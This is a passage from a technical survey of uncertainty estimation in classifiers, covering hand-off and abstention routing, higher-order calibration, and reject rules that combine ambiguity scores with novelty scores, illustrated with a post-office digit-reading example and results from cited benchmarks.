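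Asking for more information adds a fourth cost to the comparison. *CATWAY* (2026), which concerns robots that may ask about an instruction, treats a question as worthwhile when the answer reduces the expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of asking. Suppose a rescan costs 0.10 and has a 50% chance of making a scrawl as readable as a clear 7. Rescanning then has an expected cost of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.285, slightly less than the 0.30 for abstaining immediately.

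### Estimating the losses from repeated labels

A deployed system doesn't have access to IL or RL, and ordinary labelled data can't supply them. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why with a model that gives a group of X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every X-ray in the group might be ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. In either case, collecting one label per X-ray produces about 50% "cast" labels. Two independent labels per X-ray distinguish the cases, because they disagree half the time if every X-ray is ambiguous and never if the group is a mix of clear ones.

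If the loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the label (written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), the irreducible loss equals this disagreement rate, the chance that two independent labels differ. It is 0.5 for the ambiguous scans and 0 for the clear ones. The total loss is 0.5 in both groups, so the reducible loss is 0 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 for the clear ones. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.30 in these units, the system should abstain on the ambiguous scans and hand off the clear ones.

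Peale and colleagues apply this idea in a procedure they call "bin-and-estimate":

1. Divide the inputs into bins. They used the predicted class and ten levels of confidence within each class.
2. Collect a calibration set with several labels per input. For each input, store the model's prediction and the observed shares of the labels.
3. Optionally, replace the model's prediction in each bin with the average label shares for that bin.
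4. For a new input, find its bin. Average the loss of predicting each stored input's own label shares to estimate IL, and subtract this from the average loss of the model's predictions to estimate RL. Then take the cheapest action.

The post office uses the costs only in the last step, so if the clerks' wages rise or it changes how it values mistakes, it can recompute the decisions from the stored data without retraining anything.

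The number of labels per input matters because a small sample tends to look more unanimous than the population it came from. With squared loss, the estimate of IL from k labels averages (1 − 1/k) times the true value, and the shortfall is counted as RL. For an evenly split input with five labels, the expected estimate of IL is 0.40 instead of 0.50, and that of RL is 0.10 instead of 0. This error is twice the hand-off fee in the post office example. Estimating IL from how often pairs of labels disagree removes the bias. Peale and colleagues recommend a correction when labels are few, but for simplicity they didn't apply one in their experiments, including those on a dataset with five labels per item.

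Some quantities can't have repeated labels. Ahdritz and colleagues point to health outcomes, which happen once per patient. A scan, by contrast, can get independent opinions from two doctors.

Bins also mix different inputs. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of scrawls and barred 7s, because the classifier's uncertainty is the same for both. The average RL is 0.16, which is above the fee of 0.05, so the router hands off everything in the bin, including the scrawls, which gain nothing from it. Peale and colleagues prove that, when the only choice is between predicting and handing off, the extra cost of treating all inputs in a bin alike is at most half the average distance between each input's RL and the bin's mean RL. The limit here is 0.07 per digit. The actual extra cost is 0.015 per digit, and it would reach the limit at a fee of 0.16.

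Grouping inputs into bins by something other than confidence can reduce this loss. For images, Peale and colleagues suggest using a measure of blur. They also built a synthetic task in which the model makes similar predictions in two regions, although the true probability is constant in one and oscillates too fast for the model to follow in the other. On this task, the best possible router using ten bins based on the input's value did better than the best possible one using 30 bins based on the model's prediction.

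### Higher-order calibration and the regret bound

Under ordinary calibration, half of the scans given a 50% chance of needing a cast do need one. Both groups of X-rays satisfy this. Higher-order calibration, which Ahdritz and colleagues introduced, is stricter. The model must predict a mixture of label distributions, such as "half of these scans are certain to need a cast and half are certain not to", and the true label distributions must occur in those proportions among all the inputs that receive this prediction. The model's estimate of irreducible loss then equals the true average over those inputs.

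The calibration error, ε, is the smallest average change in label probabilities, summed over all classes, that would turn the predicted mixture into the true one. Peale and colleagues prove that if the loss never exceeds B, their router's average cost is at most Bε above that of the best router that treats inputs with the same prediction alike. This is because the estimated cost of each action is wrong by at most Bε/2. In the worst case, the estimate is too low by that amount for the chosen action and too high by that amount for the best action, so the chosen action costs Bε more than the best one.

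The guarantee covers every hand-off fee, abstention cost and suitable loss up to B at once. Whether it is useful depends on how ε compares with the fees. For error rates, B is 1, so an ε of 0.05 allows an extra cost of 0.05 per input, equal to the clerk's fee. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the guarantee covers it only if the designer keeps predicted probabilities away from zero.

A small ε can require a lot of data. Ahdritz and colleagues give a formula for how many inputs per bin are enough to estimate the distribution of label sets to within a chosen error. For an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence and two labels per input, the formula gives about 1,000 inputs per bin with two classes and about 8,200 with ten. In their ten-class experiment, Peale and colleagues had 5,000 calibration images for 100 bins, or 50 per bin. The formula describes the worst case, so 50 may be enough in practice,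 but the theorem alone can't show that the router's decisions were nearly optimal.

The theorem also requires the calibration inputs to come from the same source as those in deployment. If the classifier labels a shoe as a 7 with 90% confidence, the router puts it in a bin with real digits and assigns it the same losses as those digits. A system that may encounter such inputs needs a separate novelty test before the router. The cost formula doesn't provide a cut-off for that test, which is one reason engineers often use a fixed percentile of the training data.

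### Why the size of a score matters

*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated clinic to test whether a designer can skip the repeated labels and compare an ensemble's disagreement directly with the hand-off fee. The clinic can refer patients whose predicted risk is between 35% and 65% to a panel of specialists for a fee of 0.06. One group of patients is ambiguous, with a true risk of about 50%. The other consists of two hidden types, with risks of 12% and 88%, that the model can't tell apart. The benefit of a referral, defined as the reducible squared loss minus the fee, is about 0.23 for the hidden types and −0.06 for the ambiguous patients.

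The raw scores ranked the patients correctly but underestimated the benefit for patients with hidden types. They worked well when the clinic referred everyone with a positive estimated gain. When the clinic required an estimated gain of about 0.06, it excluded all the patients with hidden types, although their true gain was nearly four times that. Correcting only the predicted risk didn't help, because the average risk is about 50% in both groups. The clinic then referred almost nobody.

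Ciosek and colleagues propose a method that uses two labels per input to correct both the predicted risk and the disagreement score. It performed nearly as well as using the true risks. The method adds a little random noise to the scores and fits smooth curves to the labels, so it doesn't need bins. In a separate simulation with 20,000 pairs of labels, it raised the correlation between an undertrained ensemble's disagreement and the true spread of risks from 0.10 to 0.74.

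Evaluations that measure only ranking, such as AUROC, can't detect this kind of error. If every score is half as large as it should be, the AUROC stays the same, but the system won't hand off an input until the true reducible loss is twice the fee.

### Results on synthetic and real data

Peale and colleagues first compared ways of choosing which inputs to hand off when abstention isn't available. They ranked inputs by each method's score and plotted the average loss against the share handed off. All the experiments replaced human experts with a simulated oracle that returned the true or observed label distribution.

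The synthetic tasks have a single number as input and two classes. The true label probabilities are known, so both losses can be calculated exactly. The model learned from 10,000 labelled examples, and the calibration set had 5,000 inputs with 100 labels each. On the main task, ranking by estimated reducible loss was clearly better than ranking by total uncertainty, even after the model was calibrated. On another task the two rankings performed almost equally well, although the amount of irreducible loss varied widely. The model predicted values near 50% in the region where a hand-off would help most, so total uncertainty ranked the same inputs highest.

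They then used three real datasets with repeated human labels:

| Dataset | Task | Labels per item | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Classify small photographs into ten categories | At least 47 | ResNet-34, 87% accurate |
| SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 5 | BERT, 85% accurate |
| ChaosNLI | The same task, on 3,113 pairs of sentences that people relabelled | 100 | RoBERTa-large |

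The router did much better than using total uncertainty with the models as originally trained, many of which were badly calibrated. But the advantage largely disappeared once Peale and colleagues calibrated the models using the same bins. Most methods then came close to the best result possible with those bins. They conclude that most of the improvement came from correcting miscalibration rather than from separating the two losses, which tended to rise and fall together across the bins. An engineer with a similar dataset should therefore calibrate the classifier first and then check whether separation adds anything.

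As a supervised alternative, Peale and colleagues trained a regression model to predict the reducible loss from the input and the classifier's output. It often matched their router on synthetic data, and on some datasets it did better. On SNLI, however, a version trained for cross-entropy became less accurate at choosing hand-offs for other losses, while bin-and-estimate continued to work well. The supervised model may therefore be the better choice for a company whose costs seldom change.

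In the final experiment, the router could predict, abstain or hand off. On SNLI, Peale and colleagues fixed the hand-off cost at 0.05 and varied the abstention cost from 0.1 to 0.8. The three-action router had a lower cost than routers that could only predict or hand off, or only predict or abstain. On the other datasets, it did about as well as the two-action routers or better.

This is good evidence for offering a third action, but it doesn't show that the third action requires separate scores. The other two routers each had only two actions, and Peale and colleagues didn't test a three-action rule based on total uncertainty. Such a rule could work when the two losses rise together. For example, if IL and RL were always equal, the rule under the post office's costs would be to predict when the total is below 0.10, hand off between 0.10 and 0.50, and abstain above 0.50.

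The SNLI result probably also overstates the benefit of hand-offs. The oracle answers each item with the distribution of its five labels, and the experiment scores that answer against the same labels. With squared loss, this understates the irreducible loss by about a fifth on average, as in the calibration estimates. A real expert would have to answer without seeing the labels, so a hand-off would reduce the loss by less.

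## When one combined score does better than two separate thresholds

Many systems either accept an input and act on the prediction or reject it, and they treat every rejected input the same way. The best rule for this choice adds the ambiguity and novelty scores together and compares the sum with one cut-off. Suppose the post office moves its clerks to other work, so that every letter the classifier doesn't read goes back to the sender for 30 cents. Using the combined score would then work better than setting a separate cut-off for each score and rejecting any scan that exceeds either one.

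### A slanted boundary

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived this rule from the costs of each outcome. It uses two quantities:

- The conditional risk, r, is the classifier's expected loss on an input if that input is familiar. For the best possible classifier, it equals the irreducible loss.
- The density ratio, g, is how common an input is among novel inputs divided by how common it is among familiar ones.

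Suppose one scan in eight isn't a digit at all, and acting on such a scan costs $1, the same as misreading a digit. Among scans that look like x, familiar and novel ones then occur in the ratio 7 to g. Accepting them costs 7r + g, and rejecting them costs 0.30 × (7 + g). Accepting is cheaper when

r + 0.1g < 0.30.

With g on the horizontal axis and r on the vertical axis, the boundary is a straight line from r = 0.30 to g = 3, and the system accepts cases in the triangle below it. Two separate cut-offs accept cases in a rectangle instead. The obvious cut-offs are 0.30 for r and 3 for g, since each is correct when the other quantity is zero. That rectangle contains the whole triangle, but it also includes a corner above the line where r and g are both moderate.

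| r | g | Chance of not being a digit | r + 0.1g | Cost of accepting | Slanted line | Cut-offs 0.30 and 3 | Cut-offs 0.15 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 22% | 0.45 | $0.42 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| 0.02 | 2 | 22% | 0.22 | $0.24 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 | $0.25 | Accept | Accept | Reject |

With the looser cut-offs, the system accepts the scan in the top row, which costs 12 cents more on average than returning the letter. Halving both cut-offs fixes that mistake, but then the system returns the other two letters, which it should have sorted. No pair of cut-offs avoids both kinds of error, because they accept a rectangle of scores and the region the system should accept is a triangle.

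Designers often don't know these costs, or how many novel inputs to expect. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, therefore replaced them with a quota. The system must accept at least a share t of familiar inputs. Subject to that, it should minimise

(1 − α) × (average loss on accepted familiar inputs) + α × (share of novel inputs accepted),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of keeping out novel inputs. Their theorem says that an optimal selector puts a single cut-off on

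r + [αt / (1 − α)] × g.

In the proof, each accepted input adds to the total being minimised and counts towards the quota in proportion to its familiar density. The best strategy is to fill the quota starting with the inputs that add least to the total per unit of quota. Ranking inputs by this ratio gives the same order as the score above. With t = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the weight on g is 0.9, and the designer sets the cut-off so that 90% of familiar inputs pass. The weight doesn't depend on the share of novel inputs, which is useful because that share can change from day to day.

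Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, found the same form of rule when the total share of rejected inputs is limited. The rule becomes Chow's rule when g has no weight, and a rule based only on density when r has no weight.

When novelty is usually obvious, the rectangle is a better approximation than it appears to be in the table. Suppose novel inputs are equally common everywhere in feature space, so g is inversely proportional to feature density, and suppose g is 3 at the two-class example's log-density cut-off of −7. At the ambiguous point (0, 0), g is only about 0.12, which adds 0.01 to the score. At the unfamiliar point (0, 6), g is about 8 million. On a log-density scale, the slanted line becomes almost a rectangle with one rounded corner, and the two rules disagree mainly about inputs within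 two or three units of the novelty cut-off. The combined score therefore matters most when many inputs are both mildly unfamiliar and somewhat ambiguous.

### Why familiar data alone cannot set the boundary

To calculate g, the designer has to know what the novel inputs will look like. In a one-dimensional example from 2023, Franc and colleagues placed three familiar classes around −1, 1 and 3 and a tight cluster of novel inputs around 3. At 3, the best classifier gives the third class a probability of about 91%, and familiar inputs are nearly as common as anywhere else, so neither an ambiguity score nor the density of familiar inputs would show that an input there might be novel.

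The system had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. Conditional risk alone could not meet both targets, but the true density ratio alone met them with a reported error of 0.157 on accepted familiar inputs. Adding the two scores with a fixed weight reduced the error to 0.143, and tuning the weight to the targets reduced it to 0.133.

Now suppose the novel inputs cluster around −1 instead. The familiar training data would be identical, so a learning algorithm that sees only those data would choose the same selector in both cases, even though the best selectors differ. More of the same data would not help. In 2024, Franc and colleagues proved more generally that if there are at least two selectors to choose from, no algorithm that uses only familiar data can guarantee a nearly optimal result for every possible combination of familiar and novel inputs. They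 showed that an algorithm with that guarantee would also solve a version of novelty detection that Fang and colleagues had proved unlearnable in 2022.

Under the theorem, a novelty score can still succeed if it relies on an assumption about what novel inputs look like. Using feature density as the score in effect assumes that novel inputs are spread evenly across feature space. That assumption works well for a shoe among digits but fails for the cluster at 3.

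An unlabelled sample from deployment can replace part of this assumption. The engineer records inputs as they arrive, without anyone marking which are novel, and trains a second classifier to tell them from an equal number of familiar inputs. If a share π of the recorded inputs is novel, the odds that an input came from the recorded set are

odds = 1 − π + πg, so g = (odds − 1 + π) / π.

When half the recorded inputs are novel, the odds are 0.5 if g is 0 and 1.5 if g is 2. When only one in eight is novel, the odds for those same values of g are 0.875 and 1.125, which are much harder to tell apart.

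Franc and colleagues call their version of this method POSCOD. It estimates π along with the second classifier's other parameters. Estimating π requires some familiar inputs that novel inputs almost never resemble, because the odds for those familiar inputs fall to 1 − π. The second classifier must also be flexible enough to represent the true odds.

They tested POSCOD with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the combined loss in per cent, averaged over different quotas of accepted familiar images, with α = 0.5. Lower is better. SSB-Hard and NINCO contain novel images that resemble ImageNet's categories, while the iNaturalist images show plants that are not in ImageNet.

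| Score | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional risk, from the softmax | 17.43 | 13.50 | 9.27 |
| Estimated density ratio | 14.25 | 16.67 | 12.70 |
| SIRC, an earlier formula that multiplies the two | 14.28 | 12.67 | 8.03 |
| Weighted sum of the two | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 |

The weighted sum had roughly half the loss of the best alternative. The comparison doesn't include two separate cut-offs, so it shows that using both quantities helps but not how much the slanted boundary contributes. The conditions were also favourable, because half the recorded images were novel and they came from the same collection as the test images. With a novel share of 10%, the advantage over the best single score nearly disappeared on SSB-Hard (17.20 against 17.43), though it remained clear on iNaturalist (4.54 against 6.95).

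The formula for the weight also assumes that g is a real density ratio, but most novelty scores have an arbitrary scale. When Franc and colleagues replaced g with ASH, an existing novelty score, the sum scored 18.74 on SSB-Hard, worse than the softmax alone. Choosing the weight on the test data improved this to 16.81, so the scale caused much of the problem.

A recorded sample is most useful when later novel inputs are of the same kinds as those in the sample. Narasimhan and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 and compared three versions of their combined rule. One learned the density ratio from a recorded sample, and the other two used existing novelty scores that need only familiar data. The learned ratio did best in five of seven tests when the sample and the test contained the same kind of novel images, but in only three of ten when the kinds differed. A post office that collected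 its sample before a new style of envelope appeared might do better with an existing novelty score.

### Adding an "unknown" class

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) starts from a simpler and very common rule, in which the system rejects an input if its novelty score is above a cut-off and otherwise returns the classifier's probabilities. Engineers often set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of the scores on held-out familiar inputs. The 99% density cut-off of Mukhoti and colleagues works similarly, but they calculated it on the training images.

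A percentile cut-off can be set without costs or examples of novel inputs. It fixes the share of familiar inputs that the system rejects, here 5%, but does not show what share of novel inputs get through. With the same 95th-percentile rule, one detector could stop 90% of novel inputs and another 10%.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz object to rejecting inputs on novelty alone for three reasons. The rule ignores ambiguity, so it can reject a slightly unusual image that the classifier could easily label and accept a novel one that is ambiguous. It also gives an input just above the cut-off a probability of 1 of being unknown and an input just below it a probability of 0, so the combined probabilities are badly calibrated. Finally, the novelty score and the classifier's outputs may be on different scales, and a fixed cut-off can't correct a novelty score that grows too slowly as inputs become more unusual.

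Their remedy turns rejection into one more class:

1. Calibrate the classifier with temperature scaling and compute novelty scores for a held-out set of familiar, labelled inputs.
2. Relabel the 5% with the highest novelty scores as "unknown".
3. Fit a curve that converts the novelty score into a raw output for the unknown class, choosing the curve that minimises cross-entropy on the relabelled set.
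4. For a new input, apply the softmax to the ordinary outputs and the unknown output together.

Suppose two images have the same novelty score, so a novelty cut-off would treat them alike. The curve converts that score to a raw output of 2 for the class "unknown". For the first image, the classifier's raw outputs are 4 for the class "4" and 0 for the class "9". The probabilities are then 87% for "4", 2% for "9" and 12% for "unknown", so the system predicts "4". For the second image, the classifier's raw outputs are 1 for "4" and 0 for "9". The probabilities are then 24%, 9% and 67%, so the system rejects the image.

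This softer rule handles confident mistakes poorly. At the far point (10, 0) in the two-class example, the raw outputs might be 20 for B and −20 for A. The unknown output would then have to exceed 20 for the system to reject the point, whereas an ordinary density cut-off rejects it easily. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz show that the benefit on novel inputs is the share that only the unknown class rejects minus the share that only the cut-off rejects. The unknown class is also trained only on familiar images. This training assumes that novel inputs will be more extreme versions of the oddest 5% of familiar ones, and the non-learnability theorem still applies.

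The ImageNet experiments compared the unknown class with the 95th-percentile rule, using four novelty scores on each of five collections of novel photographs. For novel photographs, an error means accepting the image. The unknown class reduced the error rate in 18 of the 20 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and raised it in one. The average reduction was 2.3 percentage points. The largest reduction, from 58.5% to 51.1%, was on iNaturalist with a score based on distance to the nearest familiar images. Calibration error fell in all 20 comparisons, by 0.7 to 5.3 points.

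On ordinary ImageNet test images, where rejecting an image also counts as an error, the unknown class changed the error rate by at most half a point. On familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions (corrupted images, artistic renditions and a newer set of test photographs), it raised the error rate in nine of 12 comparisons, by up to one point.

The choice of novelty score affected the error rate much more than adding the unknown class did. On NINCO, the percentile rule's error rate was 77.2% with a score based on the classifier's largest raw output and 30.8% with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class mean relative to the usual spread. Adding the unknown class reduced these rates by only 2.2 and 0.4 percentage points.

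On familiar images, however, the error rate for Mahalanobis distance rose from 24.9% on the images used to set the cut-off to 34.1% on new ImageNet images, while the error rates for the other three scores changed by less than one percentage point. This is probably because its cut-off rejected far more than 5% of the new images. Engineers who use a percentile to set a cut-off should therefore check the rejection rate on a second held-out set, especially if they calculated the cut-off from the training images.

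### Giving extra weight to avoidable errors

The slanted line combines conditional risk with novelty. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for ambiguity and epistemic uncertainty, which they define as irreducible loss (IL) and reducible loss (RL). Their system must accept as many inputs as possible while keeping the average total loss (risk) and average reducible loss (regret) on those inputs within set limits. A post office might set both limits if it can excuse misreadings that any careful reader would make but wants few that a better reader would have avoided.

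The best selector puts one cut-off on a weighted average of the two true losses:

(1 − λ) × IL + λ × RL, with λ between 1/2 and 1.

The range of λ follows from weighting the two limits. If a unit of risk has weight u and a unit of regret has weight v, accepting an input adds u(IL + RL) + vRL to the weighted total, which equals uIL + (u + v)RL. Dividing by 2u + v gives a weighted average with λ = (u + v) / (2u + v). If only the risk limit matters, v is zero, λ is 1/2 and the score ranks inputs by total uncertainty. If only the regret limit matters, u is zero, λ is 1 and the score no longer depends on ambiguity. Reducible loss never gets less weight than irreducible loss because it counts towards both limits. The theorem assumes that average risk and regret are finite and that inputs practically never tie at the cut-off.

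A small change in λ can reverse a decision. The barred 7 from the post office table has an IL of 0.05 and an RL of 0.30, while the scrawl has 0.40 and 0.02. At λ = 0.5, the scrawl scores higher (0.21 against 0.175), so the system rejects it first. At λ = 0.6, the barred 7 scores higher (0.20 against 0.172). The order changes at about λ = 0.56, where avoidable errors get only slightly more weight than unavoidable ones.

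Real systems can only estimate the two losses, and in the paper's benchmark the best weighted sum of current estimates was only slightly better than the best single estimate. So a designer who uses this score should check that it beats total uncertainty before putting effort into tuning λ.

### When rejected inputs need different responses

The best choice between two actions depends only on the difference between their expected losses, which is a single number. One score is therefore enough in principle for an accept-or-reject decision, however many kinds of doubt affect that decision. A third action adds a second difference, and one score usually can't rank inputs correctly by both.

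Two scans can have the same combined score of 0.45 for different reasons. One is a familiar scrawl with r = 0.45 and g = 0. The other has r = 0.05 and g = 4, which means a 36% chance that it isn't a digit. If the only alternative to sorting is to return the letter, the system should return both. If the clerks come back, it should probably show them only the second scan, because they would be unsure about the scrawl too. To make that distinction, the system needs r and g separately, because the combined score is the same for both scans.

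The theorems therefore support combining the scores for an accept-or-reject decision, but they don't support measuring only one of them. Paplhám and colleagues also show that the best score depends on the task. The density ratio is best for detecting novelty, and the expected fall in error after retraining is best for choosing which label to request. There is no particular reason to expect a sum tuned for rejection to do well at either task.

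A combined score suits a system that treats every rejected input alike, such as a sorting machine with a single reject tray. It works best when the engineer has a recent unlabelled sample from deployment, or some other way to put the two scores on a common scale. If neither is available, adding an unknown class to the classifier is a reasonable option for a system that needs calibrated probabilities. Two separate thresholds are simpler, and they should perform almost as well as a combined score if most novel inputs are far from the training data.

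Separate scores are necessary when ambiguity and novelty lead to different responses. If those responses cost about the same, the system can use the combined score to decide whether to accept an input and the separate scores to decide how to handle rejected ones. If the costs differ widely, a single acceptance cut-off works poorly. A digit that isn't doubtful enough to justify a 30-cent return may still justify a 5-cent check by a clerk, so the system should compare the expected cost of every action, as in the three-action cost model.

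## Detecting and limiting confusion between the two scores

A system that treats ambiguity and novelty differently depends on each score measuring the right quantity. The scores are confounded if each also responds to what the other should measure. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with photographs. If a picture clearly shows an object that the model doesn't know, a person may be able to name it. If something blocks the view of the object, a new picture is needed. A blocked view often raises both scores, so a system that checks the novelty score first would send the picture to a person who can't see the object either.

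### Ambiguous inputs that look novel

In the original two-class example, the classes had centres at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and the ambiguous point halfway between them had a log density of −3.8, well above the novelty cut-off. If the centres move to (−4, 0) and (4, 0) and the variance stays at 1, the midpoint is 4 units from each centre and its log density falls to −ln(2π) − 4²/2, or about −9.8. A cut-off set so that 95% of the training data lie above it is about −5.5, so the system flags the midpoint as novel. The midpoint's entropy is still 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes, but the system checks for novelty first and so never checks the point for ambiguity.

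If an ambiguous input gets a high novelty score, the system wrongly hands it over to a human instead of hedging or abstaining. If the same score also selects label queries, the system spends some of the labelling budget on ambiguous inputs such as scrawled handwriting.

The midpoint fails the 95% cut-off once the class centres are more than about 5.4 standard deviations apart. Training for accuracy tends to push the classes apart, so a more accurate classifier can have a novelty score that is more confounded with ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues describe the same fault in DUQ, whose similarity measure falls exponentially with distance from a class centre.

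The midpoint fails only because the training set contained no examples like it. Suppose instead that a tenth of each class's examples come from the ambiguous region around (0, 0), where labellers split evenly between A and B. The Gaussian for class B is then centred at (3.6, 0), with a horizontal standard deviation of about 1.56. The midpoint's log density rises to about −4.9, while the 95% cut-off stays close to −5.5, so the midpoint passes. This probably helps explain why ambiguous digits did not have unusually low densities in networks trained on many of them.

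Wider Gaussians also let in some novel inputs. The point (7, 0) is three units beyond the original centre of B. Widening raises its log density from −7.0 to −5.3, so it passes too. An engineer can avoid this side effect by fitting a separate Gaussian to the ambiguous examples. The midpoint then has a log density of −4.1, above the cut-off of about −5.9, and (7, 0) has −7.1, below it. But the engineer has to know which training examples are ambiguous, and a task with many classes may have many ambiguous regions.

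### Novel inputs that look familiar

Feature collapse causes the opposite error. If a network gives a shoe nearly the same features as a digit, the density is high, so the system goes on to the ambiguity test and returns "7" if the entropy is low or "4 or 9" if it is high. Either mistake is likely to be worse than an unnecessary hand-off, because no person checks the image.

Wizgall and colleagues tested whether spectral normalisation helps, using their regression tasks with known excess loss. They retuned eight neural methods with spectral normalisation and, as a control, with strong weight decay, which also restrains the weights. For the four methods that compute the epistemic score from one network's features, spectral normalisation raised the score's rank correlation with the true excess loss by 0.10 to 0.11. Weight decay produced at most half of that gain. Spectral normalisation made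 no difference to methods that measure disagreement between models.

Even a network that preserves distances can miss a novel input that is no further from the training data than familiar inputs are. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether their epistemic scores could distinguish red wines from white ones. They then repeated the test on red and white wines matched by distance from the training data.

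| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 98% | 54% |
| SNGP, a distance-sensitive network | 98% | 55% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 97% | 67% |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 99.7% | 95% |

The classifier's 95% shows that the matched red wines still differed from the white wines in their combinations of measurements. A novelty score can therefore detect obviously novel inputs almost perfectly and do little better than chance on subtler ones. Ensemble disagreement did best on the matched red wines, but SNGP had tracked the true excess loss much more closely among the white wines, so a score that does well at one of these tasks may not do well at the other.

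### Counting the effect on reviewers

Suppose a batch contains 900 clear inputs, 80 ambiguous ones and 20 novel ones, and the system hands over every input that its novelty score flags. The score flags 5% of the clear inputs and 90% of the novel ones. Ideally, it would also flag only 5% of the ambiguous inputs. The table compares this ideal case with a score that flags half the ambiguous inputs and one that misses half the novel inputs because of feature collapse.

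| | Clear inputs flagged | Ambiguous inputs flagged | Novel inputs flagged | Total hand-offs | Novel inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores work as intended | 45 | 4 | 18 | 67 | 2 |
| Ambiguous inputs look novel | 45 | 40 | 18 | 103 | 2 |
| Novel inputs look familiar | 45 | 4 | 10 | 59 | 10 |

When ambiguous inputs look novel, the reviewers get 36 extra cases but don't catch any additional novel inputs. If the reviewers have time for only 67 cases, the designer has to make the novelty test stricter, which will probably cause the system to miss more of the novel inputs.

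With feature collapse, reviewers get eight fewer cases, but the system misses 10 novel inputs instead of 2. A team that monitored only the number of hand-offs could mistake this for an improvement.

The extra hand-offs could easily go unnoticed in a standard detection test. In this batch, the share of familiar inputs that the system flags rises only from 5% to 8.7%. On a curated test set with almost no ambiguous inputs, the share would hardly change.

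### Ambiguity scores that respond to novelty

A single network's entropy is arbitrary on novel inputs, as the clothing pictures showed. Mukhoti and colleagues also give a one-dimensional example with five networks. The data were ambiguous about 3.5 to 4.5 from zero on either side, and the region between −2 and 2 was outside the training distribution. All five networks had high entropy in the ambiguous regions, but in the middle region their entropy could be low or high. The ensemble's predictive entropy was high in all three regions, but its mutual information was high only in the middle one.

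If a two-threshold rule tests for novelty first, confusing novelty with ambiguity affects only the novel inputs that this test misses. The system returns one wrong label or several for these inputs, depending on their predictive entropy. A rule that uses predictive entropy alone is more prone to this confusion. In digit recognition, it would treat a picture of a shoe and an ambiguous scrawl alike, and might offer two digits for each.

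An ensemble's two scores can also interfere with each other because their sum has a maximum, as de Jong and colleagues note. For two classes, the maximum is 0.69 nats. If the mean entropy (the ambiguity score) is 0.60, the mutual information (the novelty score) can't exceed 0.09, however little training data there is nearby. A smudged numeral in an unfamiliar script could get a novelty score too low to be flagged because it is so ambiguous. The system would then offer a choice of familiar digits instead of consulting someone who knows the script.

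### Ambiguous inputs that the model has not learned well

An input can also correctly score high on both, because ambiguous inputs are often rare in the training data, so the model learns less about them. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found this pattern in ImageNet, whose training set covers ambiguous kinds of image less densely than clear ones.

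A correlation between the two scores doesn't prove that they are confounded, because an input can be both ambiguous and novel. For example, a classifier may have been trained on too few examples of a certain kind of scrawled digit to predict that readers split evenly between 4 and 9. More labels would teach it the right probabilities and lower its epistemic uncertainty, but the digit would still be ambiguous. An engineer who assumed that the novelty score was faulty and tuned it to ignore every ambiguous input would lose these useful label queries. Much of the dispute over the benchmark evidence is about how much correlation to expect.

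### Highly correlated scores on ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 uncertainty methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of them produce a range of predictions for each image, as an ensemble does, so each image has both a mean entropy and a mutual information. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between these two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99, depending on the method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. Adding corrupted ImageNet images to introduce more epistemic uncertainty lowered the correlations only slightly.

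Each type of score also worked well on the other's task. The epistemic scores predicted disagreement among human annotators notably well, and the ambiguity scores almost always detected corrupted images better than the epistemic scores did. In a two-threshold system, this confusion would send many ambiguous images to a reviewer.

To estimate how much correlation between the two scores was unavoidable, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced each estimated ambiguity score with the entropy of the annotators' labels. On ImageNet, the correlation between this entropy and the models' epistemic uncertainty was at most 0.45. They concluded that most methods' scores were much more correlated than they had to be, given the data.

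Pairing a Mahalanobis score with the entropy of a plain classifier worked much better, with a correlation of only 0.15 between the two scores. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted images and had almost no correlation with annotator disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that this pair works because its scores come from different parts of the computation, whereas an ensemble's two scores come from the same outputs. These results support the basic design of pairing feature density with softmax entropy.

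However, the Mahalanobis score had an unusual advantage because it was trained on examples of the same corruptions used in the test, at the second of five severity levels. Ensembles did better than it at the third level, and even the plain classifier did better at the fourth and fifth. The feature density of Mukhoti and colleagues, which had no such examples, was the worst of all the methods at detecting the level-two corruptions, with an AUROC of 67.5%. So the correlation of 0.15 shows that separate scores are possible, but not that a builder can get them without knowing what the novel inputs will look like.

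Corrupted images are also an imperfect test of novelty. Blur and noise remove information, so they can make an image more ambiguous as well as less familiar. Mucsányi and colleagues avoided using the original annotators' labels beyond the second level of corruption, because heavier corruption might have changed the votes. An ambiguity score that rises on a badly blurred photograph may therefore be working correctly. Sharp photographs of objects outside the known categories would be a better test of novelty.

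### Are the true quantities correlated too?

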